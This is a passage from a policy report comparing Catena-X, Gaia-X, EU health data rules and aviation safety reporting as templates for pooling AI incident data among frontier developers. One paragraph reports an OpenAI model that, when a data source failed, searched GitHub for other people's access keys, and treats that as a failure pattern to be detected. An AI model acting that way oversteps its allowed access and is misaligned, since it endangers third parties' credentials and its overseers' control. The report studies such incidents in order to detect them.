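Catena-X is therefore mostly a vertical exchange, between companies at different stages of making the same car, whereas AI developers would share horizontally, with competitors. Under the Catena-X rules, almost everything they exchanged would be an exception, and the sender and recipient would each have to assess whether it was legal. If six developers each sent one report to the other five, those 30 exchanges would require 60 assessments. An AI association would have to replace these case-by-case assessments with a standing approval for certain kinds of report.

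The direction of sharing also affects companies' incentives to share. A carmaker that learns of a defect in a supplier's brake sensors may demand compensation or switch suppliers, but it is unlikely to start selling brake sensors itself. An AI developer that learns of a rival's safeguard failure already competes for the same customers. Companies in a supply chain hold different evidence about the same product, so each has something the other needs. *Data Sharing is Caring* (2025), which draws on 22 interviews with experts on two data spaces, reports that participants in Catena-X barter data for data.

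Some knowledge does reach competing carmakers through the suppliers they share. A Catena-X supplier that learns of a faulty part from one customer's notification can send its other customers a "quality alert" without revealing whose cars broke down. In AI, a company that tests models for several developers, or sells them the same security software, could sometimes pass on warnings in this way. But it would hear only about failures that involved its own work, which would exclude many incidents inside a laboratory.

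### Finding the cause of a defect

Quality management is the use of Catena-X that comes closest to pooling AI incidents. Under the older practice, which the industry calls "part tourism", companies ship broken components between workshops, carmakers and suppliers until someone finds the fault. The carmaker knows which vehicles have failed and where, while the supplier knows when and under what conditions it made each part. Explaining the failure may require both sets of data.

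Eclipse Tractus-X's *Adoption View*, a guide from the open-source project that develops software for Catena-X, explains how the two companies combine this evidence. They first agree on the component, the purpose of the analysis and the data each will supply. Either company can refuse to share a particular kind of data. They then create a "quality task", a uniquely numbered record that describes the case and states what should happen to the data when the case closes.

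The carmaker supplies descriptions of the vehicles, the fault codes stored in their electronics, and customers' complaints. The supplier adds production data and its test results for returned parts. They can update the data weekly, for example, and each analyses it with the software it prefers. The first version of Catena-X's *CX-0123 Quality Use Case Standard*, from 2024, also provides for fault codes from similar vehicles without the problem, for comparison with the faulty ones.

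In an example from the Tractus-X guide, an engine component starts to trigger more fault codes than usual. Workshops have not yet seen more repairs, but the trend shows up within days in data the cars transmit. An employee at one of the companies notices it, alerts the joint team and checks whether it is just an artefact of the data. The team then compares running times, software versions and weather conditions, and finds that a software update has changed a diagnostic algorithm, which now reports a fault too often in hot weather.

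The companies correct the algorithm in the next update and tell workshops that this code needs no repair on that software version. They monitor the data for several months to see whether the code appears less often. In this example, sharing the data also keeps mechanics from replacing working parts.

Once the team understands a defect, it can record a "failure pattern", a set of filters that picks out the affected vehicles. The first version might combine two fault codes, a type of diesel engine and sales in the United States. After the team finds the cause, it can replace these symptoms with the number of a bad batch of control units. Companies can share the pattern and apply it to other fleets, including future models.

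AI developers could borrow this idea without the rest of Catena-X. For the OpenAI model that searched GitHub for other people's access keys, a pattern might specify an agent with internet access, a data source that fails to respond, and a search for credentials soon afterwards. Another developer could run that filter over its own logs without seeing OpenAI's. It would also be useful to know how many similar tasks ended without trouble, the equivalent of the data on healthy vehicles. One report of a model looking for keys doesn't show whether this happens once in a hundred failed requests or once in a million.

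The analogy has limits. Carmakers that buy the same faulty control unit have the same defect, and standard fault codes make it fairly easy to look for. Two AI developers' models come from different training runs, and their logs may record different things, so a pattern found at one company would be a reason to search at another but might not appear there. This approach would also be less suitable for red-team findings, which attackers could use directly.

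Free riding is also less of a problem in the quality use case. A supplier that withholds its production data may never get an explanation, because the field data alone is not enough. It might still prefer to withhold the data if the explanation would show that it has to pay. The Tractus-X guide includes a data format for the warranty claims that carmakers send to suppliers, so the companies know that a finding may lead to a bill.

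### Measured results

Catena-X reports that BMW and its suppliers now detect faults four months earlier on average, which can save up to a few million euros for a single component. Connecting a supplier for its first component takes five weeks instead of several months, and further components from the same supplier can take as little as two weeks. In one case, the companies reduced the number of vehicles suspected of having a camera system fault from 1.4 million to 14.

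These effects are large, and in the camera case it is easy to see how the data produced them. But the figures come from companies and organisations with an interest in the project, and their accounts differ. BMW Group puts the gain from its exchange with Bosch on a particle sensor and steering gear at "up to" four months, while the association gives four months as an average. SAP describes the camera case as a recall that shrank to 14 cars, whereas the association describes a suspected fault and a later press release refers to an inspection. Avoiding a recall of 1.4 million cars saves far more than avoiding an inspection of them, or than ruling most of them out a few weeks sooner than other methods would have.

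The published accounts also do not separate the effect of the data space from the effect of sharing data by any means. BMW and a supplier could have combined the same records over an ordinary secure connection. Catena-X probably shortens the set-up time, because standard formats and terms make the tenth exchange quicker to arrange than the first. There have not been many exchanges so far. According to the association, BMW, Schaeffler, Bosch and four other suppliers will "soon" extend the system to ten of the thousands of components in a car.

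### How many companies have joined

SAP counted almost 200 members of the association in March 2025, up from 28 partners in the first development consortium. Members help to write the standards, so this is not a count of the companies that exchange data. The association has published targets for that number more readily than totals. Automotive World's *Catena-X* reported that the association wanted to attract more than 1,000 new suppliers within a year. Catena-X's June press release, *€23 million Data Space Accelerator launched to fast-track SME integration* (2026), gives no figure for connected companies, but it states that eight of the world's ten largest automotive suppliers exchange data through Catena-X. Deutsche Telekom's *T-Systems fast-tracks Catena-X supplier onboarding* makes the narrower claim that eight of the ten largest suppliers from Germany, Austria and Switzerland have registered.

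Twin City Hub's *Data Exchange in Manufacturing* (2026) reports that more than 690 companies, including 14 carmakers, take part in the battery and automotive branch of Japan's Open Data Spaces.

Small suppliers have been the hardest to bring in. Catena-X charges a company with revenue below €100 million €1,500 a year to exchange data with up to 20 partners. An application costs about €7,200 a year on average and a connector at least €1,200. That adds up to roughly €9,900 a year, before the cost of linking the software to the company's own systems. The association estimates that exchanging five certificates through Catena-X saves €3,300. If that held for a small supplier, it would need to exchange about 15 certificates a year to cover these costs. That is realistic for a company with several plants and many customers, but perhaps not for one with a single workshop.

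The German economics ministry is now paying suppliers to join. Under the €23 million accelerator, a company can receive up to €15,000 for connecting and exchanging certificates, and up to another €15,000 for adding a second use. It gets the money only after a verified exchange with at least one partner, and it has to finish within 2026. The first payment would cover about a year and a half of the costs above. The target is up to 800 companies by the end of the year, according to Twin City Hub.

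Even if the programme reaches that number, that may be weak evidence that companies will share bad news. The certificates show, for instance, that a factory meets the ISO 9001 quality standard. Suppliers are happy for customers to see them and already upload them to one customer portal after another. Sharing defect data is a later and harder step, which many of the new participants may never take.

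### Critics and replies

The German business magazine *WirtschaftsWoche* called Catena-X the country's biggest "IT-Luftnummer", roughly a lot of hot air. Ganser raised this himself in an interview with automotiveIT and conceded that the criticism was fair, and that the association had reached the market much later and won customers more slowly than it had intended. He blamed differences in corporate culture and unexpectedly strong demand from North America and Asia, which forced the developers to deal with global requirements early. He also complained that critics looked only at the software and overlooked the standards, the governance and the operating company. On another occasion he defended the pace, asking who could call it slow to unite an entire industry in three years.

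His defence is reasonable where it concerns the institutions. Getting competitors to agree on one rulebook is difficult, and AI developers have not done it. But a rulebook is only useful if companies exchange data under it, and some of the project's supporters have also been cautious about that. At the Munich motor show in September 2025, Catena-X declared that it was "no longer an idea or a pilot". Nine months later Lars Nagel, who heads IDSA, said in the accelerator's press release that the value of industrial data spaces had so far "largely been based on theoretical models and isolated pilot projects". He expects the accelerator to provide the missing evidence.

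Another complaint is that Catena-X is too complicated. Benedikt Altrichter works for MHP, a consultancy that sells connections to the data space. In the firm's *Five Years of Catena-X*, he accepts that the complaint was justified a few years ago, when joining meant a complex IT project, but says a company can now set up its first exchange in less than a day. He thinks the main obstacle is that small suppliers want to know what they will gain and how soon the investment will pay off.

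### Why companies joined

Carmakers' buying power is probably the main reason suppliers have joined Catena-X. Registration has been part of BMW Group's procurement process since April 2025. In September 2025, Volkswagen's head of procurement said the company would require suppliers to commit to Catena-X in new contracts. Deutsche Telekom lists Ford among the carmakers that now require a connection.

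Regulation gives the carmakers a reason to insist. From 2027, EU law requires batteries to have digital passports, with data on materials and carbon footprint that carmakers must collect from their suppliers. Chinese rules add another incentive. Catena-X notes that a company in China can wait up to five months for permission to send certain data abroad. It planned to start a service in mid-November 2026 that would let companies create one battery passport for both China and Europe.

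Public money paid for much of the groundwork. The German government put more than €100 million into the founding project between August 2021 and July 2024, according to DLR's *Digitalisation of the automotive value chain*. The economics ministry (then BMWK) had €150 million for the wider Manufacturing-X programme, which extends the approach to other industries. Verstraete, Ferreira Morais and colleagues studied three data spaces, including Catena-X, in *Data Spaces Business Models* (2025). One of the imbalances they found was the use of public funds for initial operations. They identified network effects and standardisation as the main incentives to join.

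It is harder to tell how much trust in the technology contributed. The carmakers' demands and the accelerator both came well after the 2023 launch, which suggests that connectors and usage policies did not attract enough suppliers by themselves. Suppliers may have trusted the technology and still held back, because a network is worth little to its first members however good its software is, and someone usually has to press companies to join. *Motives and Incentives for Data Sharing in Industrial Data Ecosystems*, a 2023 case study of Catena-X, identified seven motives and eight incentives for sharing data. It started from the premise that many companies were not yet willing to join any data ecosystem because they did not see what they would gain. If that is right, doubts about the value held companies back more than fear did. But suppliers might have resisted the carmakers' demands much harder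 if joining had meant uploading their production data to a database that their customers controlled. The promise that data stays with its owner may have mattered mainly because it made those demands easier to accept.

Frontier AI developers share no customer that has as much power over them as a carmaker has over its suppliers. A government that buys from all the developers could make joining a data-sharing scheme a condition of its contracts, and a regulator could require them to join by law.

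An incident-sharing scheme could also pay for results, as the accelerator does, though €15,000 would be too little to influence a frontier developer. In the six-developer example, a payment of more than 3 units per report would make sharing the better choice. The accelerator only has to verify that data has gone from one company to another, whereas anyone paying for incident reports would have to judge whether each described a serious failure or a trivial one that the developer had written up for the money.

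## Gaia-X: certifying identity and compliance, and a disputed record

A carmaker in Catena-X mostly exchanges data with suppliers it already knows, but a company that wants to use an unfamiliar cloud service or share data outside its own industry has to decide how far to trust what the other party says about itself. Gaia-X, the association that grew out of a 2019 Franco-German initiative, works mainly on this problem. It says it does this by building a network of "Digital Clearing Houses" and a framework for verifying claims.

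### Why Gaia-X did not build a cloud

European companies kept much of their data with a few American cloud providers, and Gaia-X's founders hoped to link many European providers into an alternative. The association later scaled this plan for a large federated cloud down to a common framework for exchanging data, according to El Español's *Gaia-X relega su gran promesa de interconectar los espacios de datos* (2026).

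Otto and Tardieu (2025) defend the change in *Data Sharing*. Otto sits on the association's board and Tardieu used to chair it. They write that re-creating a European cloud industry to compete with the largest providers "is no longer the preferred option". Three of those providers hold over 65% of the European market, and a newcomer would have to match years of massive investment. So aerospace, energy and car companies instead listed what they needed from any cloud provider, and Gaia-X turned the lists into voluntary labels. A buyer can ask for a label instead of inspecting each provider itself.

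Labels cost far less than data centres, but they help buyers only when a suitable service is available, and they don't help small European providers compete on price. Gaia-X was therefore bound to disappoint anyone who expected it to produce a rival to Amazon.

### How a company gets a credential

Suppose some makers of brake sensors are considering storing their production data with a French cloud storage company. The company first proves its identity by obtaining a signing certificate from an approved provider, which must verify details such as the company's business registration, address and telephone number.

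The company then assembles three credentials, as Gaia-X (2026) explains in its June magazine. The company signs two of them itself. One gives its legal name and the countries of its headquarters and legal address, and the other records that it accepts Gaia-X's terms. For the third, a notary service looks up the company's registration number in an official database, such as the EU's VAT register, and signs the result.

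The company sends all three to a Digital Clearing House, an accredited service that runs Gaia-X's checking software. According to Gaia-X's *Tech Theater Day 2* (2025), the software's basic functions include checking signatures, the data format and whether the signing certificate comes from an approved source. If everything passes, the clearing house returns a signed participant credential.

Next, the company describes its storage service. Gaia-X's *Compliance Document*, which reached version 3.0.0 in May 2026, sets criteria for contracts, data protection, security, portability, European control and sustainability. The company can meet some criteria with a declaration, such as a link to the contract it offers customers, but others require a certificate from an independent assessor working to a recognised standard such as ISO 27001 on information security. The clearing house checks that the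 assessor is entitled to issue that kind of certificate. If the evidence is a document, the company also supplies a hash, a short digital fingerprint that stops matching if anyone edits the document.

A service that passes receives a signed credential that lists its name, its level, the version of the rules and an expiry date. A sensor maker's software can check the signature and the date automatically. A storage service that runs on another company's servers can't have a higher level than those servers.

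### The label levels

Every service in Gaia-X has to meet a minimum called Standard Compliance. Three optional labels add further requirements.

| | Standard Compliance | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed declaration with automated checks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data protection under EU law | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independent assessor checks some criteria | No | No | Yes | Yes |
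| Customer data stays in the European Economic Area | No | No | If the customer wants | Always |
| Provider has its headquarters in Europe | No | No | No | Yes |

Independent checks are rarer at the upper levels than the table suggests. For several criteria, including the one that requires a documented contract, the provider only has to declare that it complies, whatever the level. For others, certification is compulsory only once Gaia-X has recognised at least two standards that an assessor could use. For example, Level 3 forbids non-European shareholders from controlling the provider, but the document lists no recognised standard for checking this, so a declaration is enough.

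The May 2026 version also suspended a rule that accredited notaries must convert Level 2 and Level 3 certificates into machine-readable credentials. Gaia-X will restore the rule when at least three independent notaries are on the market. Until then, providers may submit the evidence themselves.

The software has its own releases, and version 3.0, called Danube, came out in November 2025. Gaia-X's *Architecture Document 25.11 Summary* (2025) explains that Danube separates the rules from the software that checks them. An industry or country can supply its own rules, and one data space can accept credentials issued in another. But in June 2026, Gaia-X's tool for new participants still worked with the previous software release and version 2.5 of the rules. That need not cause trouble, since participants usually have up to twelve months to adapt to a new version.

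### What a label proves

The *Compliance Document* borrows two terms from an international standard. Validation confirms that a claim is plausible, while verification confirms with objective evidence that it is true. Much of a clearing house's automatic checking is validation. It checks that a declaration contains the required information, but does not check the content of the supporting documents. If the French company declares that customers can retrieve all their data when they leave, the clearing house does not test whether they can.

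The sensor makers still know that a registered company with a confirmed number made and signed the statement, which would help them in court if the statement turned out to be false. They also know where the company says its headquarters are, and the notary's database can often confirm the country. At Level 3, an assessor has confirmed that the data stays in Europe. Gaia-X will mark the company's signing key as untrusted if it becomes aware that an inaccurate statement conceals a breach of the rules, but this depends on somebody noticing the error.

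A label reveals much less about the data that participants exchange. The *Compliance Document*'s eight criteria for data exchange require, among other things, that the provider has legal permission to share the data, that the offer includes a usage policy and that the recipient has accepted the contract. None requires the data to be accurate or complete. A supplier could pass every check and still send a carmaker a list of faulty brake sensors with half the serial numbers missing.

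Gaia-X does not promise otherwise. Its architecture summary defines trust as one party's decision, after weighing the risks, to rely on another to do something. A footnote adds that people in digital ecosystems typically rely on the other party's assertions being correct rather than directly on its actions.

### Credentials for evaluators and incident reports

Gaia-X's December 2025 magazine says many other groups will need to adapt its system by changing the criteria or introducing completely new rules, for example for healthcare or aerospace. An association of AI developers could adapt it to define a credential for independent evaluators, the outside organisations that test models.

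A clearing house could easily confirm an evaluator's legal name and that a recognised assessor had signed the credential, but independence is harder to confirm. The association could break independence down into conditions an accountant can check, such as a rule that no developer owns shares in the evaluator or supplies more than 20% of its revenue. An evaluator that earns $6 million of its $10 million annual revenue from one developer would fail. One that earns $2 million from each of five developers would pass, but it might still soften a report to keep a customer. It might also soften a report on a developer it hoped to win as a customer, which an accountant could not detect from its books.

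The rule on non-European shareholders raises the same difficulty. Gaia-X defines control as the ability to exercise decisive influence over a provider, whether through legal rights or in practice. Company records show legal rights, but influence in practice may be undocumented.

A credential certifying that a developer reports all its incidents would be even weaker. A notary can check a VAT number in a public register, but only the developer has a list of its own incidents, and even that list may be incomplete.

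An assessor could examine the developer's internal logs. Suppose monitoring software raised 1,000 alerts in a year, and one of them came from a serious incident that the developer hid. A random sample of 100 alerts would have only a 10% chance of including that alert. To exceed the 60% detection rate needed in the six-developer example, the assessor would have to examine more than 600 alerts. If the developer had hidden ten such incidents, a sample of 100 would have about a 65% chance of including at least one of them. But no sample would reveal an incident that never triggered an alert.

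The assessor could certify the reporting procedure instead, for example by checking that engineers can report an incident without going through the product team. Gaia-X takes this approach to contracts, looking at the provider's documented policies and not expecting to evaluate each contract. A good procedure makes concealment harder, but a developer can still ignore it when an incident is embarrassing enough.

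Narrower credentials would be more useful. An assessor could sign a statement that it had examined 600 of 1,000 alerts and found no unreported incident, so readers would know how far to rely on it. A trusted intermediary could sign a statement that a developer had submitted its third-quarter report. Other members' connectors could require this credential before releasing their own reports, which would enforce the rule that firms must contribute data to receive it. However, a developer could still satisfy the rule by reporting only its least informative incident.

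### American and Chinese members

Gaia-X admitted the companies it had hoped to make Europe less dependent on, including Microsoft, Amazon, Google and China's Alibaba and Huawei, although it reserved seats on its board for European companies. In November 2021 Scaleway, a French cloud provider and founding member, announced that it was leaving, complaining that the association had lost sight of its original aims and that its slow progress was helping the dominant providers.

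Gaia-X had reasonable grounds for admitting non-European cloud providers. They already stored much of the data that European companies might want to share, and a standard they ignored would have reached few customers. Buyers could also exclude them by requiring the Level 3 label, which companies headquartered outside Europe can't get. But a provider that would lose business under a strict rule has a reason to argue for a weaker one or for delay, and it can do so in a working group even without a board seat.

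Frontier developers would face a similar conflict if they wrote the criteria for their own credentials. They know more than anyone else about how their models fail, but they would be setting a test they had to pass.

### "Minimal so far"

In his September 2024 report on European competitiveness, Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, judged that "results are minimal so far" from Gaia-X, Catena-X and Andromède, an older French cloud project. That was a bit harsh on Catena-X, which had been running for less than a year, but Gaia-X was already five years old. Draghi still proposed that companies in ten industries, including cars and energy, contribute data to train shared AI models.

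Otto and Tardieu quote the judgement near the start of their article. They quote the same sentence again later, saying the report "rightly mentioned" it, but stop before the words about minimal results. They then argue that all the new data spaces use foundations laid by Gaia-X.

Their argument about time is better. BoostAeroSpace, a scheme that Airbus and three other manufacturers use to buy parts, took almost eight years to pay for itself. Otto and Tardieu expect the main uses of the large new data spaces to break even by the end of 2027. If they are right, Draghi judged the projects too early. But they also describe Agdatahub, a French agricultural data space that closed in November 2024 because it could not cover its costs. It had connected 85,000 farmers and had strong support from the farming unions, so patience and a large membership do not guarantee success.

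In June 2026 Gaia-X counted more than 600 services in a catalogue of CISPE, a European association of cloud providers, and more than 200 use cases in its flagship projects. Fourteen of the services, fewer than 3%, complied with Level 3. The requirements may be hard to meet, or few customers may be asking for the label. Otto and Tardieu put the number of clearing houses at one or two per country.

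These numbers are good evidence that Gaia-X has produced more than documents. They are weaker evidence against Draghi's criticism, because a use case can be anything from a demonstration to a service that companies depend on every day. Better evidence would be the number of credentials that companies check before a real exchange of data, or the number of data spaces that cover their own costs.

Gaia-X has said for some time that it is moving from pilots to real use. In January 2026, InfoQ (2026) reported that Gaia-X's chief executive, Ulrich Ahle, had said the tools were ready to scale. By October, he was warning in El Español's *Ulrich Ahle (Gaia-X)* (2026) that data spaces must be able to survive when the public money runs out.

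Six weeks later El Español reported that Gaia-X, under a new chief executive, was playing down its promise to link data spaces. In 2027 it would concentrate on putting its existing technology into production and applying it to AI agents. The change is odd, because only a year earlier Gaia-X's press release on the Danube software (2025) had presented links between data spaces as its breakthrough. The work on agents may still prove useful, because a company that receives a request from an AI agent will want to know whom the agent represents, and the architecture already allows credentials for agents. Gaia-X also still attracts interest. Leadersnet's *Gaia-X-Gipfel lockte 400 Teilnehmer aus über 30 Ländern nach Wien* (2026) reported 400 people at the association's summit that month, though attending a conference is a much smaller commitment than sharing data.

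### EU money and law

Public money has paid for much of the work on data spaces. A Gaia-X table that Otto and Tardieu reproduce adds up to €1.74 billion in national and EU funding, including €421 million from Germany. The total includes some projects only loosely related to the industrial schemes, such as €280 million for health data and €240 million for Destination Earth, a digital model of the planet. The EU's post-pandemic recovery fund supported many of these investments and is now running out.

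The European Commission still wants data spaces to grow. In the Commission's *Looking back at GAIA X Summit 2025* (2025), Thibault Kleiner, one of its directors, said it was time to "scale up and federate" them so that they could power AI. The Commission's Data Union Strategy, published in November 2025, treats data spaces largely as a source of data for European AI companies, which is a different purpose from helping companies warn each other about failures.

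Two laws matter most for data spaces. The Data Act gives users of connected machines a right to the data those machines generate, so a factory can pass on data from its equipment even if the manufacturer would rather keep it. The Data Governance Act requires data intermediaries, the companies that run sharing services for others, to stay neutral and bars them from using the data for their own purposes. Otto and Tardieu explain the aim with the example of Amazon, which runs a marketplace and competes with the merchants on it.

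The Commission also proposed changes to these laws in November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. One bill in the package, separate from the one changing the AI Act, would merge the Data Governance Act into the Data Act and make registration voluntary for intermediaries. It needed agreement from the European Parliament and the Council to take effect.

A sharing scheme for six named AI developers might not count as a regulated intermediary, because the Data Governance Act exempts services for closed groups. The developers would still have good reason to follow the neutrality rule, because if one of them ran the intermediary, it could read every rival's incident reports.

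## Health and aviation: sharing through a trusted public body

A public authority doesn't sell AI models, so it is an obvious candidate to be a neutral intermediary for AI developers. EU law gives public bodies this role in health, where they will decide who may study patients' data, and in aviation, where they collect reports of mistakes from rival airlines.

### A duty to hand over health data

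*Regulation (EU) 2025/327 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) creates the European Health Data Space. One part helps patients and doctors see medical records across borders. Another covers secondary use, meaning research, policymaking and other uses beyond treating the patient.

For secondary use, hospitals, device makers and other holders of health data must describe their datasets for a public national catalogue, whereas in Catena-X each company decides whether to offer a dataset. Holders have three months to deliver data requested by a health data access body, the public authority in charge, or six if the body grants an extension. Individuals and the smallest companies are exempt unless their country decides otherwise.

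The access body can charge a holder a penalty for each day of delay. Fines can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. After repeated breaches, the body can also bar the holder from applying for other organisations' data for up to five years, but the holder must still supply its own data. The club of six AI developers could only exclude a firm that withheld its reports, and would then never see those reports.

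### One request, from application to result

Suppose a Danish university team suspects that the battery in one pacemaker model runs down early in some patients. The team needs hospital records and the manufacturer's data from the devices. It applies to the Danish access body, names everyone who will see the data, and explains what it wants to find out and how it will prevent misuse. Research into the safety of medical devices is a permitted purpose, but advertising and setting insurance premiums are not.

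The access body has three months to decide, or six in difficult cases. It must supply anonymous data if that is enough for the research. This team has to match each battery to a patient's medical history, so it can ask for pseudonymised data instead, in which codes replace names and only the access body or a trusted third party keeps the key. The dataset generally excludes patients who have opted out.

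After issuing a permit, the body collects the data from the hospitals and the manufacturer and puts it in a secure processing environment, a computer system where the team can analyse the data but cannot take it away. Only the people named in the permit can log in, and the system records what they do.

When the team has its answer, it asks to download a table of battery failures by model and patient age. The access body checks the table first, because only non-personal data may leave the environment. If one row showed a single failure in a 97-year-old, the body would presumably make the team merge some age groups. The team must publish its results within 18 months of finishing the analysis, and the data must be deleted from the environment within six months of the permit's expiry. The team's employer can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of turnover if the team takes personal data out or tries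 to identify the patients.

Under the standard deadlines, the team would wait eight months to start work: three for the decision, three for the holders to deliver the data and two for the access body to prepare it. With both extensions, it would wait 14 months. That may be tolerable for a study of pacemakers, but an AI developer checking whether its rivals have seen a new kind of failure would probably have released another model by then.

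A team that needs only statistics can ask the access body to do the analysis. The body returns a table, in about six months where possible, and the team never sees the underlying records.

Turkmayali counts these rules as compute-to-data, which means running the analysis where the data is already held, but hospitals first send their records to the access body. A simplified procedure comes closer to compute-to-data, because a hospital or company that the state has approved as a "trusted health data holder" can run the secure environment itself.

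### Who decides what is a trade secret

The pacemaker's manufacturer may object that the data would reveal how its battery software works. This concern is reasonable because permitted research includes developing new products, and a rival could apply for the same data.

The manufacturer can't use trade secrets as grounds for refusing to share the data. It has to tell the access body which parts are sensitive and why, and the body decides how to protect them, for example by making the applicant sign a contract with the manufacturer. If no measure would satisfactorily address a serious risk to the trade secret, the body must deny the applicant access to that data. Either side can complain about the decision.

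A provider's refusal is final in a data space, whereas under the health rules a manufacturer that exaggerates its secrets has to convince an official. A similar rule would be useful for AI developers' reports, but the official would need to understand the material. A trained checker can spot a table row with only one patient in it, but would need to know a good deal about how developers train models to notice that a chart of model failures reveals a training method. Many people with that knowledge work for the developers.

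### Not before 2029

The regulation starts to apply on 26 March 2027, and each country must name its access bodies by then. The duty to supply data for secondary use begins in March 2029 for most kinds of data, including hospital records, and in 2031 for some others, such as genetic and clinical trial data. So the pacemaker team could not apply before 2029. Nobody yet knows whether the access bodies will meet their deadlines, but they will have to publish their average waiting times.

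EMA, the EU's medicines regulator, reports that its DARWIN EU network, which uses health data for regulatory research, had started 100 studies by its third anniversary in 2025. That is decent evidence that a public body can do useful work with data partners, but little evidence of what will happen when a public body demands data from an unwilling company.

### How aviation collects its mistakes

Aviation has much more experience with compulsory sharing. *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) replaced a directive from 2003 and has applied since November 2015. It covers "occurrences", meaning events that endangered an aircraft or could have done so if nobody had corrected them, so it includes near misses.

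Suppose a crew sets its altimeter wrongly and flies towards the runway too low, until an air traffic controller warns them. The captain has 72 hours to report this to the airline, and the airline has another 72 hours to tell the national aviation authority or, in some cases, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). If the airline identifies a safety risk in its analysis, it must send its preliminary findings and planned remedies within 30 days of the captain's report. Staff can also report hazards they aren't required to report, such as a confusing chart.

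The authority stores the report in a national database without the names of the people involved. It then has 30 days to send the report to the European Central Repository, which holds occurrence reports from the whole EU. If the problem might require action in another country, the authority must pass on the information as soon as possible.

Regulators and accident investigators can search the entire repository online, but other airlines can't. An airline has to ask an official for information and explain why it wants it. If the information has nothing to do with the airline's own aircraft or operations, the airline normally gets only a summary or an anonymised version. EASA (2025) reports that even these requests go into a restricted part of the repository's website. The airline may use the information only for the stated purpose and may not pass it on without written consent. A data space's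 usage policy sets much the same conditions, but here the airline accepts them on a form and an official decides whether to believe its stated purpose.

The repository treats the anonymity of individuals and of companies separately, and an AI scheme would need to do the same. It never records the pilot's name, but it does record the airline and the aircraft's registration. An authority can therefore see which airlines report suspiciously little, while a rival that receives an anonymised report cannot tell which airline it came from. Brundage and colleagues wanted roughly the same arrangement for AI incidents.

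Compulsory reporting also works better in aviation because many people from different organisations see the same event. The controller who warned the crew must report it too, so if the captain keeps quiet, the controller's report will expose the omission. An incident inside an AI laboratory may have just as many witnesses, but they usually all work for the developer.

Even so, only half of air accident investigations under international rules lead to a public final report, according to IATA, the airlines' trade association (Orban, 2026, *IATA warns only half of air accident probes yield public final reports*). If authorities often fail to publish their findings on crashes, a duty to investigate AI incidents would not by itself ensure that other developers learned the results.

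### Protecting the people who report

A pilot who admits to setting the altimeter wrongly might reasonably fear losing their job. The regulation therefore forbids employers from punishing staff for what they report. Subject to national criminal law, a state must not start proceedings over an unintentional breach that it learns of only through such a report. People in aviation call this approach "just culture". The protection doesn't cover wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk. Each state must also designate a body that staff can complain to if their employer retaliates.

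The same idea could help with hidden AI incidents. Suppose ten engineers know of an incident that their company has chosen not to report, and each has a 10% chance of telling an outside body. If they decide independently, the body has a 65% chance of hearing about it, just above the detection rate that made sharing worthwhile in the six-developer example. In practice they would talk to each other and might all stay silent, so the true figure could be much lower. Small changes in each engineer's willingness to report would also make a large difference, since at 5% each the chance falls to 40%.

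The protection does less for companies. The regulation bars authorities and organisations from using the reports to assign blame or liability, but its preamble leaves third parties' right to bring civil claims to national law. An injured passenger could still sue the airline. Similarly, an AI developer worried about a negligence claim would still have that worry even if its engineers were fully protected.

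### Data4Safety: pooling flight data

Occurrence reports depend on somebody noticing a problem and writing it down. Since 2015 EASA has been developing Data4Safety, a voluntary programme that combines such reports with the data that aircraft record in flight, as well as air traffic and weather data. EASA (2024) listed 59 members in October 2024:

| Members | Number |
|---|---|
| National aviation authorities | 24 |
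| Airlines | 14 |
| Air traffic control organisations | 8 |
| Airports | 8 |
| Aircraft manufacturers (Airbus and Boeing) | 2 |
| Associations of pilots and air traffic controllers | 2 |
| EASA | 1 |

Direct rivals such as Ryanair, easyJet and Wizz Air all belong to Data4Safety. Lufthansa and Air France were not on the list of members. Kinders (2025), in *Introduction to Data4Safety (D4S)*, put the 14 member airlines' combined fleet at about 1,935 aircraft, or 29% of the commercial aircraft in EASA's member states.

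These airlines give flight data to a programme that includes the authorities that supervise them, so they need some assurance that the data won't be used against them. The programme's principles rule out using it for commercial gain or for targeted supervision of a company or person. EASA's *2024* (2024), an update on the programme, adds that an outside contractor collects, protects and processes the data under a panel of members. EASA chooses the contractor, so the two are not fully separate. The data is stored in Frankfurt on Microsoft's cloud, the kind of dependence that Gaia-X's founders hoped to reduce.

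Members must keep what they learn confidential, and each decides whether others can see data that identifies it. They can also compare their figures with the rest of the group's without learning whose figures those are, which EASA calls blind benchmarking.

Kinders also lists a "rule of three" among the protections. It appears to mean that the platform shows figures for an airport only if at least three airlines contributed to them. Suppose the platform showed that two airlines had a total of 30 dangerous approaches at an airport. An airline that had ten of them could work out that the other had 20. With three airlines, each could work out only the total for the other two, unless two of them shared their figures.

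### What the pooled data has revealed

Members see far more of the results than the public does. The first detailed studies covered wrongly set altimeters and poor take-off performance. In a separate presentation in *Demo Sessions*, Kinders (2025) gave average rates between 5.7 and 10.5 risky events per 1,000 approaches. If an airline's own rate rose to ten, such figures would help it tell whether other airlines' rates had risen too or something was wrong with its own training.

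The clearest public example concerns satellite navigation. Some ground transmitters jam the signals that aircraft rely on, and others "spoof" them by sending false signals that make aircraft miscalculate their position. EASA's system detects signs of both in the positions that aircraft broadcast and combines them with pilots' reports from the central repository. Its map for 2024 distinguishes severe, permanent jamming from occasional interference and marks the areas where spoofing is regular. No single airline flies to enough places to draw such a map from its own reports. But anyone with a receiver can pick up the broadcasts, so the map depended only partly on companies sharing confidential data.

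EASA and IATA agreed at a workshop that European airlines should share interference events through occurrence reporting and Data4Safety. In March 2026, EASA and EUROCONTROL, which helps to manage Europe's air traffic, published a joint action plan against interference (EASA, 2026). It is hard to tell how much the pooled data contributed to the plan, or whether Data4Safety has prevented any accidents. The programme was due to move from development to normal operation in 2026, and EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS) 2026* makes using big data to manage safety risks a strategic priority.

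### Compared with exchange between connectors

| | Catena-X | European Health Data Space | Occurrence reporting | Data4Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is sharing compulsory? | No, but large customers may insist | Yes | Yes | No |
| Whom must the provider trust? | Each recipient | The access body | The authorities | EASA and its contractor |
| What could a break-in at that body or company expose? | Data it has received from partners | Data collected for current permits | Reports from the whole EU, without staff names | Pooled flight data and reports |

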